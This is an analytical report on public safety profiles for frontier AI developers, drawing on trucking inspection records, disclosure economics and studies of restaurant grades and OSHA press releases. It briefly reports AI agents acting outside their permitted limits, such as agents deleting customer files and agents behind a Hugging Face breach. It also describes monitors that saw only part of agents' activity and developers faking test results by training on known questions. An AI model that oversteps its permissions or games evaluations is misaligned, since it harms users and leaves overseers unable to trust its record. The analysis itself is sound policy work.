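# Public Safety Profiles of AI Developers Built from Audit, Inspection and Incident Records

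## What a public safety profile is and which records it needs

A public safety profile is a searchable page of audit, inspection and incident records about one company. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US agency that regulates truck and bus safety, keeps some of the most detailed profiles. FMCSA's *AMS CARRIERS LLC* (2026) covers a company in Santa Ana, California, with three trucks and three drivers. In the 24 months to February 2026, officers inspected the company's trucks and drivers 26 times and found a total of 52 violations in 18 of those inspections. The page lists each violation with its date and place, including a missing turn signal in California, a driver in New Mexico with no record of his hours, and a tire with too little tread.

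The page also lists two crashes, one with an injury, and notes that it includes crashes regardless of who caused them. Federal investigators reviewed the company in October 2025 and recorded no serious violations, and the company has paid no penalties in six years. Yet inspectors ordered a driver off the road in 27.3% of driver inspections, compared with 6.7% nationally. The company has had so few inspections that one order more or less would move its rate by about four percentage points, so the gap may be less alarming than it looks. For two of the seven safety categories, the page shows only "Not Public".

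No public authority keeps such a page on any AI developer, though private groups grade some of the companies in report cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the closest thing to a full profile, an "AI assurance tracker". On this public website, an independent oversight body would post each company's stated policies, the regulations that apply to it, its incident reports, its lead auditor and that auditor's latest conclusions, and would keep the entries up to date. Neither the body nor the website exists yet.

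### The records and the words for them

An audit is an independent examination, usually by a hired third party, of whether a company's claims and practices meet a stated standard. A familiar example is an accounting firm's check of a company's annual accounts. Because audits vary greatly in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves given the auditor's access and independence. The levels range from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that can rule out deception on any point that matters.

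An inspection is an examination by a public authority that can demand access, as when an officer stops a truck and checks its brakes. A company usually chooses and pays its auditor, but it cannot turn an inspector away. The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) explains that roadside truck inspections have six levels, each of which checks only some of the possible violations, and that the results go into a federal database. In that book, an expert panel reviewed the FMCSA's methods, and much of what it found about trucks applies to other industries.

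An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits, such as a truck crash or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) permanently deleting a customer's files. The number of incidents on record depends on the threshold for recording them. For example, FMCSA's *Help Center* explains that a crash enters the record only if it killed or injured somebody or left a vehicle in need of a tow. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a brake failure on an empty road.

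Incident counts mean little without a measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which incidents could have occurred. Two crashes in two years would be a much worse record for a company with three trucks than for one with three thousand. The FMCSA estimates exposure by averaging the number of vehicles a company had registered on three dates over 18 months and combining that average with the mileage the company reports. An AI developer's profile would need a similar measure, perhaps the hours that its agents run.

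A profile displays records, while a rating sums them up in a score, grade or category. The FMCSA keeps the two separate. It bases its formal safety rating (Satisfactory, Conditional or Unsatisfactory) on an investigation at the company's premises, not on the roadside record. Some profile pages no longer show the rating at all; FMCSA's *Q TRAVEL LLC* (2026), on a Las Vegas bus company with one vehicle, directs readers to a separate system for it. Readers who see only the records have to judge for themselves how a missing mud flap compares with a bald tire. A rating spares them that judgment, but if it is published without the records, they have to trust whoever did the weighing. Companies also then have a single target, which they can game, meaning that they improve the rating without improving the safety it is meant to measure.

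Most ratings also need a data sufficiency rule, which sets the minimum number of records a company must have before it is scored. FMCSA's *JOSE M GRACIA HARVESTING INC* (2026), on a Florida company that carries passengers, has monthly entries going back to 2010. In the unsafe driving category, most entries since 2012 read "Less than 3 driver inspections with violations" instead of a percentile.

A public safety profile depends on a disclosure regime, the rules that decide which records are made, who receives them and which are published. In American trucking, for example, a 2015 law lets the public see a freight company's inspections, crashes and investigation results, but not its percentile ranks against similar companies. According to the FMCSA, enforcement officers who log in see everything, and a company that logs in sees its own complete results.

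### Three uses, and why one page may not serve them all

People want safety profiles for three different purposes: to inform buyers and the public, to direct regulators' attention, and to press companies to improve.

Buyers need information they can understand and compare, with few errors, because they cannot investigate for themselves. Two insurance analysts told the National Academies panel that percentile ranks gave their industry a common language for deciding what cover to offer and at what premium. A representative of freight brokers complained to the same panel that the disclaimers on the FMCSA's website confused customers. He said brokers and shippers were now ending up in court for picking the wrong carrier. FMCSA's *SAFER* describes a simpler product for buyers, a free "Company Snapshot" that gives a single carrier's safety rating (if it has one), a summary of its inspections, and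 its crashes.

A score used only by regulators can be cruder than one shown to the public. If it wrongly flags a careful company, the regulator may send a warning letter or make an unnecessary visit, and the visit should correct the mistake. If the same error appears on a public page, the company may lose customers before anyone looks into it. The National Academies panel thought the trucking score sorted most carriers sensibly, but it worried that small companies, which have little data, could be wrongly flagged or wrongly cleared.

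Pressure works on companies when they fear losing business to rivals or paying more for insurance, and when they can see which changes would improve their standing. A percentile rank doesn't show this well. A trucking company's rank depends on the records of all the others in its group, so the rank can fall in a month when the company did nothing different, and no company can easily calculate its own rank. A ranking can therefore help an inspector decide whom to visit next but be a poor guide for the company. Publicity may also make companies less willing to share safety methods with each other, as one witness warned the panel.

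The 2015 law in effect kept one set of scores for two audiences. The National Academies panel said it could not recommend for or against publishing the percentiles, and that a proper answer would take a trial in which the agency released some of them at random or under controlled conditions. Brundage and colleagues see a similar problem with AI audits. Some audits help a customer decide whether to buy, while others have to support commitments between parties who do not trust each other. A single standard would be too weak for the second purpose or needlessly demanding for the first.

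### Structure, process and outcome

The choice of records matters as much as the choice of audience. In 1980 Avedis Donabedian, a scholar of health care, sorted measures of medical quality into three kinds: structure (what an organization has), process (what it does) and outcome (what happened). The National Academies panel applied his scheme to trucks, and the AI column below extends it to AI developers.

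| | Hospital | Trucking company | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | A computer system for ordering treatments | A written maintenance program | A safety framework and a security team |
| Process | Heart attack patients who leave with the right prescription | Drivers who keep to legal hours | Safety tests actually run before each release |
| Outcome | Deaths within 30 days of admission | Crashes | Harm, or agents acting outside their limits |

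A safety framework is a company's published account of how it identifies and manages severe risks from its models. Its existence is easy to check but is weak evidence of safety, since a company can write a good framework and then ignore it.

Audits mostly provide evidence about structure and process. A shallow audit may confirm only that the documents are in order, while a deeper one can establish whether staff followed them. Inspections mainly provide evidence about process. A worn brake found on a truck, for example, is a sign of how the company maintains its fleet. Incident reports record outcomes. Near misses fall between process and outcome because something went wrong but caused no harm. Brundage and colleagues, drawing on aviation and other safety-critical industries, call them frequent early warnings of later failures.

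The outcomes everyone cares about can be too rare to show which companies are safer. In 2012, large trucks in the United States had 1.42 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. From this rate, the National Academies panel calculated that an average truck driving 150,000 miles a year would go about 470 years between fatal crashes, and a truck twice as dangerous about 235 years. On those figures, a three-truck company of average safety has roughly a 94% chance of going ten years without a fatal crash. For a company twice as dangerous, the chance is about 88%, so a decade without a fatal crash gives a customer almost no help in telling the two apart.

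Regulators therefore rely on violations instead, which are far more common than accidents and point to something the company can fix. But violations enter the record only when somebody inspects, and inspectors do not choose trucks at random. A process measure like this also deserves weight only if companies that score badly on it go on to have more accidents. That can at least be tested for trucks, because the FMCSA draws on 3.5 million inspections and investigations and 100,000 crash reports a year.

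### What sets AI developers apart

The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are very few of them. Brundage and colleagues name seven companies when they give examples of AI safety policies. The National Academies panel, by contrast, counted about 500,000 active trucking companies, enough to compare each with hundreds of others of similar size. A percentile among seven companies is only a rank, and one company's bad year can change everyone's position. However, an authority could examine each developer in depth, which no agency could do for half a million trucking companies.

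AI developers' products also change quickly. A truck changes little in the month after an inspection, but an AI developer may alter the model, the software around it or the safeguards within weeks, and users find new uses for it in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. A profile built from these checks would have to show which version of a system each finding concerns and when the finding expires.

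Secrecy is another problem, though some of it is justified. An officer can inspect a brake by the roadside, but the evidence about an AI model is held inside the company. Publishing the details of a safeguard can help people defeat it, and a developer may use its most dangerous systems only internally, where no outsider will test them. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has, and companies took part voluntarily. In many cases the public page would have to summarize evidence that its readers cannot see, so they would have to rely heavily on the independence of whoever wrote the summary.

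The biggest difficulty is that the harms people fear most are too rare to count. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act addresses catastrophic risk, which Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suppose that seven companies each go five years without such an event. If events occur independently at a constant yearly rate *r* per company, the chance of seeing none in those 35 company-years is *e*^(−35*r*), which is above 5% for any *r* below about 0.086. The clean record would therefore still be compatible with one catastrophe every twelve company-years, an unacceptable rate. It also couldn't be used to rank the companies, because they would all have a count of zero.

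A profile could count smaller failures, such as deleted files, leaked data and agents that ignored an instruction, but it is unclear how well these would indicate the risk of larger ones. A company's rate of minor agent errors may reflect how careful it is in general, or it may mostly reflect how many customers it has and how diligently it reports. In trucking, crash reports can eventually settle such a question, but the equivalent data for AI would have to come from catastrophes that we hope never happen.

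### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until recently, there were few official records from which to build a profile. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the laws that changed this. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, a legal category of serious event that the New York and Illinois laws also use. Those two laws take effect at the start of 2027, and the Illinois law also requires independent audits. In November 2026, New York opened a portal where large frontier developers must register. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, these are developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Incidents such as the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,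 also gave the public more reason to want a company's record in one place.

The new filings do not yet provide enough information for a profile. The statute, on the New York State Senate's website, requires a registering company to list its offices, owners and contacts, which identify the company but don't describe its safety. Incident reports go to a new state office, which will publish an annual summary, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. That summary might not let readers look up an individual company.

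No single body of evidence can show whether a full profile would make AI safer. Economic theory can show when disclosure should help and when it should backfire, but only under the theory's assumptions. Randomized experiments can prove that publishing a rating or changing an auditor's incentives altered behavior, but so far only in other industries. Researchers can check long-running inspection scores against later accidents, which tests whether the scores predict accidents but not whether publishing them made anyone safer. Incident collections prove that certain things happened, but researchers can't calculate a rate from them without exposure data. Laws, audits and report cards are the only evidence that concerns AI developers directly. They show which records exist and what outsiders can learn from them, but most are too new to show an effect on safety.

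## What economic theory predicts about disclosure and ratings

A well-known argument in economics implies that firms will reveal how good their products are without being forced to. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a box of apples. The buyer knows only that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, while the seller knows the exact number. The seller may stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

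The same reasoning applies to a whole market. Suppose AI developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers at first assume a silent developer scores the average, 50. Every developer above 50 then gains by publishing its score. Those still silent average 25, so customers lower their guess to 25, and every developer above 25 publishes. The guess drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only the worst developer has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them, and described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

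Grossman showed that unraveling occurs even with a monopolist, so the small number of frontier developers would not prevent it. If unraveling worked for AI safety, a law against lying would be enough, and a public authority would have little reason to build safety profiles.

### Why AI developers can stay silent

Unraveling requires disclosure to be free. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) gives two reasons why it isn't. Details of a developer's monitoring could help attackers, and evidence of weak safeguards could hurt its reputation. Only the security risk is a cost in the theory's sense, because skeptical customers would assume weak safeguards if the developer stayed silent. A modest cost is enough to keep many firms silent. If disclosure costs the equivalent of 20 points of score in the example above, every developer below 40 stays silent.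 A developer at exactly 40 is indifferent, because publishing would net it 20, the average score of the silent group. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that firms may systematically disclose bad news too when outsiders are unsure how much disclosure costs a firm.

Claims also have to be verifiable. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model will never help build a weapon is closer to the doctor's. For such cases, Grossman proposed a warranty, which a firm with a bad product cannot afford to offer on the same terms. A developer could promise to pay for files that its agents delete, but it could not credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

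The theory also requires buyers to know that a silent firm has something to hide. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Nobody can verify that statement about AI incidents, so a developer with no incidents and one hiding ten could both have profiles that list no incidents. A developer may also not know about all of its own incidents. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two cases it reported, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents.

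A duty to publish safety test results can discourage a firm from testing. Suppose that a test costs 1 and that its result, once published, is equally likely to raise or lower the firm's value by 10. A firm that must publish either result loses 1 on average by testing, so it chooses not to test. A disclosure rule for AI developers therefore needs to be paired with a rule about which tests they must run.

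Limited attention causes a different problem. Milgrom proved that if a buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller can do best by reporting the most favorable ones. A customer who reads only three of a developer's forty test results will see the best three. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI suppliers, who can advertise flattering benchmarks and say little about safety risks. A profile with a fixed format would prevent the company from choosing which facts to report.

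Many buyers are also less skeptical than the theory requires. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, found that a firm is less likely to disclose a possible harm when more of its customers are unaware of it. Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose among AI systems that varied in quality. Without information about the systems, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Seeing each system's accuracy helped them avoid the bad ones, but participants with full information still delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

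The most serious gap for AI safety, in my reading of the theory's assumptions, would remain even if every customer were perfectly rational.

Unraveling works only if buyers will pay more for a safer product, and a business that wants a fast coding agent may pay nothing extra to reduce a risk that falls mostly on strangers. A developer could then stay silent about catastrophic risk without losing revenue, even if everyone drew the right conclusion from its silence.

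Careful developers still have a reason to want public records. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

### How fine a grade to publish

When disclosure is costly and voluntary, a vaguer grade can leave the public better informed. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) compares ways of grading firms that must decide whether to apply for certification. If scores again run from 0 to 100, applying costs the equivalent of 40 points, and the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 80 apply. A firm at 60 would net 20 by applying, but buyers would value it at 40 without certification, the average score of all firms below 80.

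If the certifier publishes only a "pass" for scores above 50, buyers value a certified firm at 75 and an uncertified one at 25. The firm at 60 nets 35 by applying, rather than 25, so it applies, as does every other firm above 50. Buyers learn less about the best firms but more about those in the middle, and their average squared error falls by about half. An "honors" scheme that gives a plain pass to firms between 40 and 80 and publishes exact scores for those above 80 does better still. When applications are cheap, however, exact scores work better than a simple pass or fail.

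The argument applies only where firms can refuse to take part. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found fine-grained grades on just 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels, but on all five mandatory ones. A voluntary audit program for AI developers might therefore start with a pass mark, while a profile built from compulsory filings can use detailed grades without losing participants. Their model treats each firm's quality as fixed, so it doesn't account for the fact that a firm just above a pass mark has little reason to improve.

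The pass mark also has to be demanding. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) showed that when a standard is weak, the firms that barely meet it have the most reason to boast, so a good firm that advertises its pass can look mediocre. Coarse grades can also benefit the rater. In Goel and Thakor's model (*Information reliability and welfare*), a credit rating agency wants to please both the companies it rates and the investors who rely on it, and broad categories keep it from inflating ratings too far.

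### Effort moves to what is measured

Even an accurate rating can make a company less safe overall. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks and whose personal burden depends on the total effort. The employer can tie pay to imperfect measures of some tasks. The worker puts each additional hour where it earns most, so raising the reward for a measured task draws hours away from an unmeasured one.

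Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests do not capture. Holmstrom and Milgrom, who use this example, proved that a flat wage can be better than a bonus in such cases, even when the bonus uses a good measure. The harder the neglected tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured ones should be.

An AI developer's rating might count harmful answers and deleted files, which outsiders can observe, but leave out how well the company guards its models against theft or supervises the agents it uses internally. If a good rating is valuable enough commercially, the company could then move staff away from the less visible work. This would happen only if the tasks compete for the same people and money. A better monitoring system might reduce both kinds of failure, and rewarding the company for fewer visible failures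 would then help reduce the others too.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers can directly restrict what workers do where rewards would distort effort, and can assign easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A regulator could similarly rate developers on what it can count, set minimum requirements for the rest, and enforce those requirements through inspections.

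### Tests that firms can fake

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a statewide test. This is falsification, which calls for a different remedy than misdirected effort does. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) examines how to design a test when the firm taking it can secretly alter what the test measures, as carmakers did with software that cut emissions only during testing.

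Suppose a product scoring 50 or more out of 100 is safe enough, approval is worth 20 to the firm, and faking each extra point costs 1. With a pass mark of 50, any firm whose product scores between 30 and 50 can profit by faking a pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta propose raising the pass mark, in this example to 70. A firm at 45 would then have to spend 25 to gain 20, so it does not fake. A firm at 55 spends 15 on faking and passes, which is the right result because its product is safe.

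If approval is worth 80, even a pass mark of 100 does not deter cheating, because a firm with a true score of 40 would spend 60 to fake a perfect score and gain 80. The best test instead approves that firm 25% of the time when it is honest. Honesty then gains it 20 on average, the same as cheating, so it has no reason to cheat. Some unsafe products are approved, but fewer than if every such firm faked a perfect score.

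A public authority could hardly defend either scheme for AI models. The tougher pass mark relies on some safe firms cheating, the lottery requires the authority to knowingly approve unsafe products, and both require it to know how much effort or money faking takes. Perez-Richet and Skreta's more practical finding is that methods of detecting falsification help most when faking takes little effort or money, and that when it takes none, a test is informative only if faking can be detected. Faking many AI tests probably takes almost none, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them.

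### When a rating suppresses the reports behind it

Incident reports pose a harder problem than tests because the company often decides whether the record exists. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1991) derived the rule that an offender reports only if reporting costs no more than the penalty for hiding multiplied by the chance of discovery.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer loses 10 if it reports an incident and 40 if it hides one and is caught. It reports only if the chance of being caught exceeds 10/40, or 25%. If a public rating then falls with every reported incident, and each fall costs the developer another 5 in lost business, the threshold rises to 15/40, or 37.5%. A developer whose chance of being caught is between 25% and 37.5% would report without the rating but not with it.

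The rating can then make a careless developer look safer than a careful one. Suppose the careful developer has four incidents and outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering each, while the careless developer has ten and the chance is 30%. Without the rating, both report everything, and the public sees four incidents against ten. With the rating, the careful developer still reports its four, but the careless one hides all ten, and outsiders discover about three of them.

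The table applies each of the main remedies to the careless developer.

| Situation | Chance of discovery | Cost of reporting | Penalty for hiding | Expected cost of hiding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 30% | 10 | 40 | 12 | Reports |
| Rating added | 30% | 15 | 40 | 12 | Hides |
| Better detection | 40% | 15 | 40 | 16 | Reports |
| Heavier penalty | 30% | 15 | 60 | 18 | Reports |
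| Credit of 5 for early reports | 30% | 10 | 40 | 12 | Reports |

All three remedies restore reporting, but they differ in how strongly they encourage prevention. An incident costs the developer the smaller of the cost of reporting it and the expected cost of hiding it. That is 15 with better detection or a heavier penalty, but only 10 with the credit. A credit of 3 would make reporting no worse than hiding and keep the cost of an incident at 12. A larger credit produces no additional reports in this example and weakens the incentive to avoid incidents.

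Better detection is the most attractive remedy in theory, but it may be the hardest to achieve. Victims sometimes detect incidents themselves. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16, five days before OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. When an incident stays inside a developer, there is no outside victim to report it, so discovery may depend on employees. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty, perhaps the 10–30% that two US financial regulators offer.

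Heavier penalties are cheaper to enact, and Kaplow and Shavell's optimal scheme sets the penalty for lying as high as possible. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (2019) finds that punishing lies helps even when a regulator cannot get everyone to tell the truth. But if the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty in the example would have to exceed 300, and a company cannot pay more than it has. The duty to report must also be clear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, and suggests that uncertainty about the law's scope may be part of the reason. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), citing experience with cyber insurance, warns that fear of liability can also lead companies to suppress what their investigators find.

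Credit for early reports often takes the form of a safe harbor, which Brundage and colleagues describe as reduced penalties, or immunity, for companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and fix it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that without such protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. Even when a legal safe harbor lowers the fine, customers can still read about the incident and leave. The rating could help by treating hidden incidents more harshly than reported ones. If a developer lost 20 in rating on top of the 40 when a hidden incident was discovered, the threshold would return to 15/60, or 25%.

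Developers need to be penalized least for reporting near misses, because outsiders will almost never discover them. If the chance of discovery is 1% and the penalty for concealment is 40, a developer reports only if it would lose less than the expected penalty of 0.4 by doing so. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes anonymized voluntary reports to a government database, which would bring that loss close to zero. The public could learn from those reports, but they could not appear on a company's profile because they would be anonymized.

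Requiring companies to share information is not enough if they can still slant it. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, modeled competing banks that pool warnings about money laundering. In their simulations, compulsory sharing achieved 56% of the best possible welfare, compared with 54% without sharing. A scheme that rewarded banks for warnings that later proved accurate achieved 87%. AI regulators could copy that scheme for common failures, but they would have almost no outcomes against which to check warnings of catastrophes.

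Theory cannot establish how large any of these effects are. If a reported incident cost a developer 0.5 in lost business instead of 5, the threshold would rise only from 25% to 26.25%, and the rating would suppress few reports. The rating would also give the developer little reason to become safer, because the prospect of losing customers motivates a company both to hide incidents and to prevent them.

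## Experiments on whether public ratings and independent auditors change behaviour

Researchers have measured how strongly publicity affects restaurants, workplaces, mines and hospitals, and have tested an auditing reform at Indian factories. Only the Indian study randomly assigned firms to the new rules. The others are natural experiments, in which a new law or policy affected some firms and not others. Their conclusions depend on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

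### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing a grade card for the restaurant's window after each hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B, and the 70s a C. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants before and after the change.

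Compulsory display of hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by an estimated 4.4 points out of 100, after allowing for two changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

Scores probably improved partly because inspectors were lenient. Once the cards appeared, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation to give a restaurant an A instead of a B. They therefore looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors cannot influence, and estimated that the cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%.

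Their data also provide rare evidence on whether unraveling happens in practice. For part of 1998, some cities in the county let restaurants choose whether to display the card. Scores rose by 3.25 points during this period, though restaurants may have expected their city to make display compulsory soon. But customers did not treat a missing card as bad news. The change in revenue did not differ significantly between restaurants with an A, a B, a C or no card. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers assumed a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. Customers could make the same mistake about an AI developer with a blank profile.

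The hospital result became one of the most influential findings in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the result in 61% of the debates they examined. The three researchers had accepted it themselves until they tried to plan a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. After a reanalysis, they concluded that there was little credible evidence for it.

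### Why the two restaurant studies disagree

Both teams get similar results when they run the original model on the original years, but they disagree about what would have happened in Los Angeles without the cards.

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues gathered hospital data from 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports back to 1964, and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before the original study began. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Illness then fell across the region as egg producers adopted stricter safety measures. Northern California had no comparable fall because it had not had the outbreak. By comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state, Jin and Leslie therefore attributed to the restaurant cards a fall in illness that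 came from the end of the egg outbreak.

Salmonella rates fell by similar amounts in Los Angeles and neighboring Orange County, which has not graded restaurants in modern times. From 1994 to 1999, the rate fell from 25.2 cases per 100,000 people to 11.8 in Los Angeles, and from 24.8 to 11.0 in Orange County. In 1998, when Los Angeles introduced the cards, the rate fell by 20% there and 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues also ran the original model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced the cards, and found a benefit about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

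The 2003 model also had a statistical fault. It used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison because restaurant hygiene should not affect them. It should have let foodborne and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends both inside and outside Los Angeles, but it did so only inside Los Angeles and assumed one shared trend everywhere else. The table shows how this affects the results when the rest of Southern California is the comparison area. Changes are on a logarithmic scale, where −0.19 is a fall of about 17% and +0.09 a rise of about 9%.

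| Change in hospital admissions after the cards | Foodborne illness | Other digestive illness |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| Rest of Southern California, actual | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Rest of Southern California, as the 2003 model fits it | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Using the model's figures for Southern California, foodborne admissions fell by 0.14 more in Los Angeles than elsewhere, and other digestive admissions rose by 0.13 more. The cards therefore appear to have reduced foodborne admissions by about 0.27, or 24%. Using the actual figures, both differences and the apparent effect nearly disappear.

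Correcting this fault alone does not overturn the original result. The correction reduces the estimated benefit of compulsory cards from about 27% to 18% when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of California over the original years, using the slightly larger figures from Ho and colleagues' replication. The benefit becomes statistically indistinguishable from zero only when Ho and colleagues also account for the outbreak, either by comparing Los Angeles with its neighbors or by counting campylobacter, the other leading foodborne infection.

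Jin and Leslie (2019), in their *Reply*, accepted that Los Angeles did no better than the rest of Southern California, but maintained that it did better than central and northern California. They proposed that the restaurant grade cards might have improved hygiene across Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers 55,000 square miles and that admissions had been falling since 1994, four years before the first card. The apparent benefit also shows up across the region in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors had not yet reached many of Los Angeles County's 20,000 restaurants. When Handan-Nader and Ho added two earlier years of data, only Southern California had matched the trend in Los Angeles before the cards.

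The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, but the reanalysis does not prove that the cards failed. In the corrected comparison with Southern California over the longer period, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 14% fall in admissions to a 23% rise. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers and restaurants responded to the grades still stands.

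The dispute shows the risk of judging a disclosure policy by rare harms. Los Angeles County averaged only 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, so a single outbreak could hide any effect of the cards. Ho and colleagues calculated that they would have struggled to detect even a 20% fall in admissions in their planned Seattle trial. An evaluation of AI safety profiles would therefore need to measure something more common than serious incidents, such as how often agents exceed their permissions in a standard set of tests.

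Later work suggests that how a grade reaches customers matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports on a collaboration with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco to post hygiene scores on Yelp. The scores lowered purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants lowered intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert. The quality of the grades matters too. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious flaws in how grading was designed and practised. In New York, scores varied so much between inspectors that the grades were unreliable.

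### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the main US regulator of workplace safety, and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever a company's penalties reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to measure how publicity about one company's penalties affected other companies.

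A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the larger fine called for a press release. Employers did not know about the cutoff, and penalties did not bunch around it, so it was largely chance which of these violators were publicized. Johnson found that over the next three years, inspectors recorded an average of 1.7 fewer violations, a drop of 73%, at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers of a publicized one. Inspections triggered by deaths or other serious accidents also became less common nearby.

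Johnson estimated in his published paper that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. His 2017 draft gave a figure of 40 or more, so the comparison with inspections is less certain than the finding that publicity helped.

Regional offices also did not follow the rule strictly. According to the draft, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points. The observed difference was therefore only about half a violation per inspection. The figure of 1.7 is that difference scaled up to estimate the effect of issuing a press release, and the scaling also magnifies any error in the difference.

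Another weakness, which Johnson explains in the paper's appendix, is that researchers can observe compliance only at workplaces that somebody inspects. If press releases changed which workplaces OSHA inspected, violations could seem to fall even if safety had not improved. Johnson addressed this by using inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, and the decline in serious accidents supports his interpretation.

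*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that the press releases led neighboring workplaces to improve only where labor unions were strong. The most likely explanation is that workers used the bad publicity to demand safer conditions, which they could do only if they had bargaining power. Johnson reported in 2022 that the effect was also larger in areas with strong local newspapers.

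*The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) used the same cutoff and found that press releases increased whistleblower tips at nearby workplaces in the same industry by about 15%. The effect was stronger when the press release mentioned OSHA's whistleblower program and in counties with stronger protections for employees. The extra tips led to more inspections and more detected violations.

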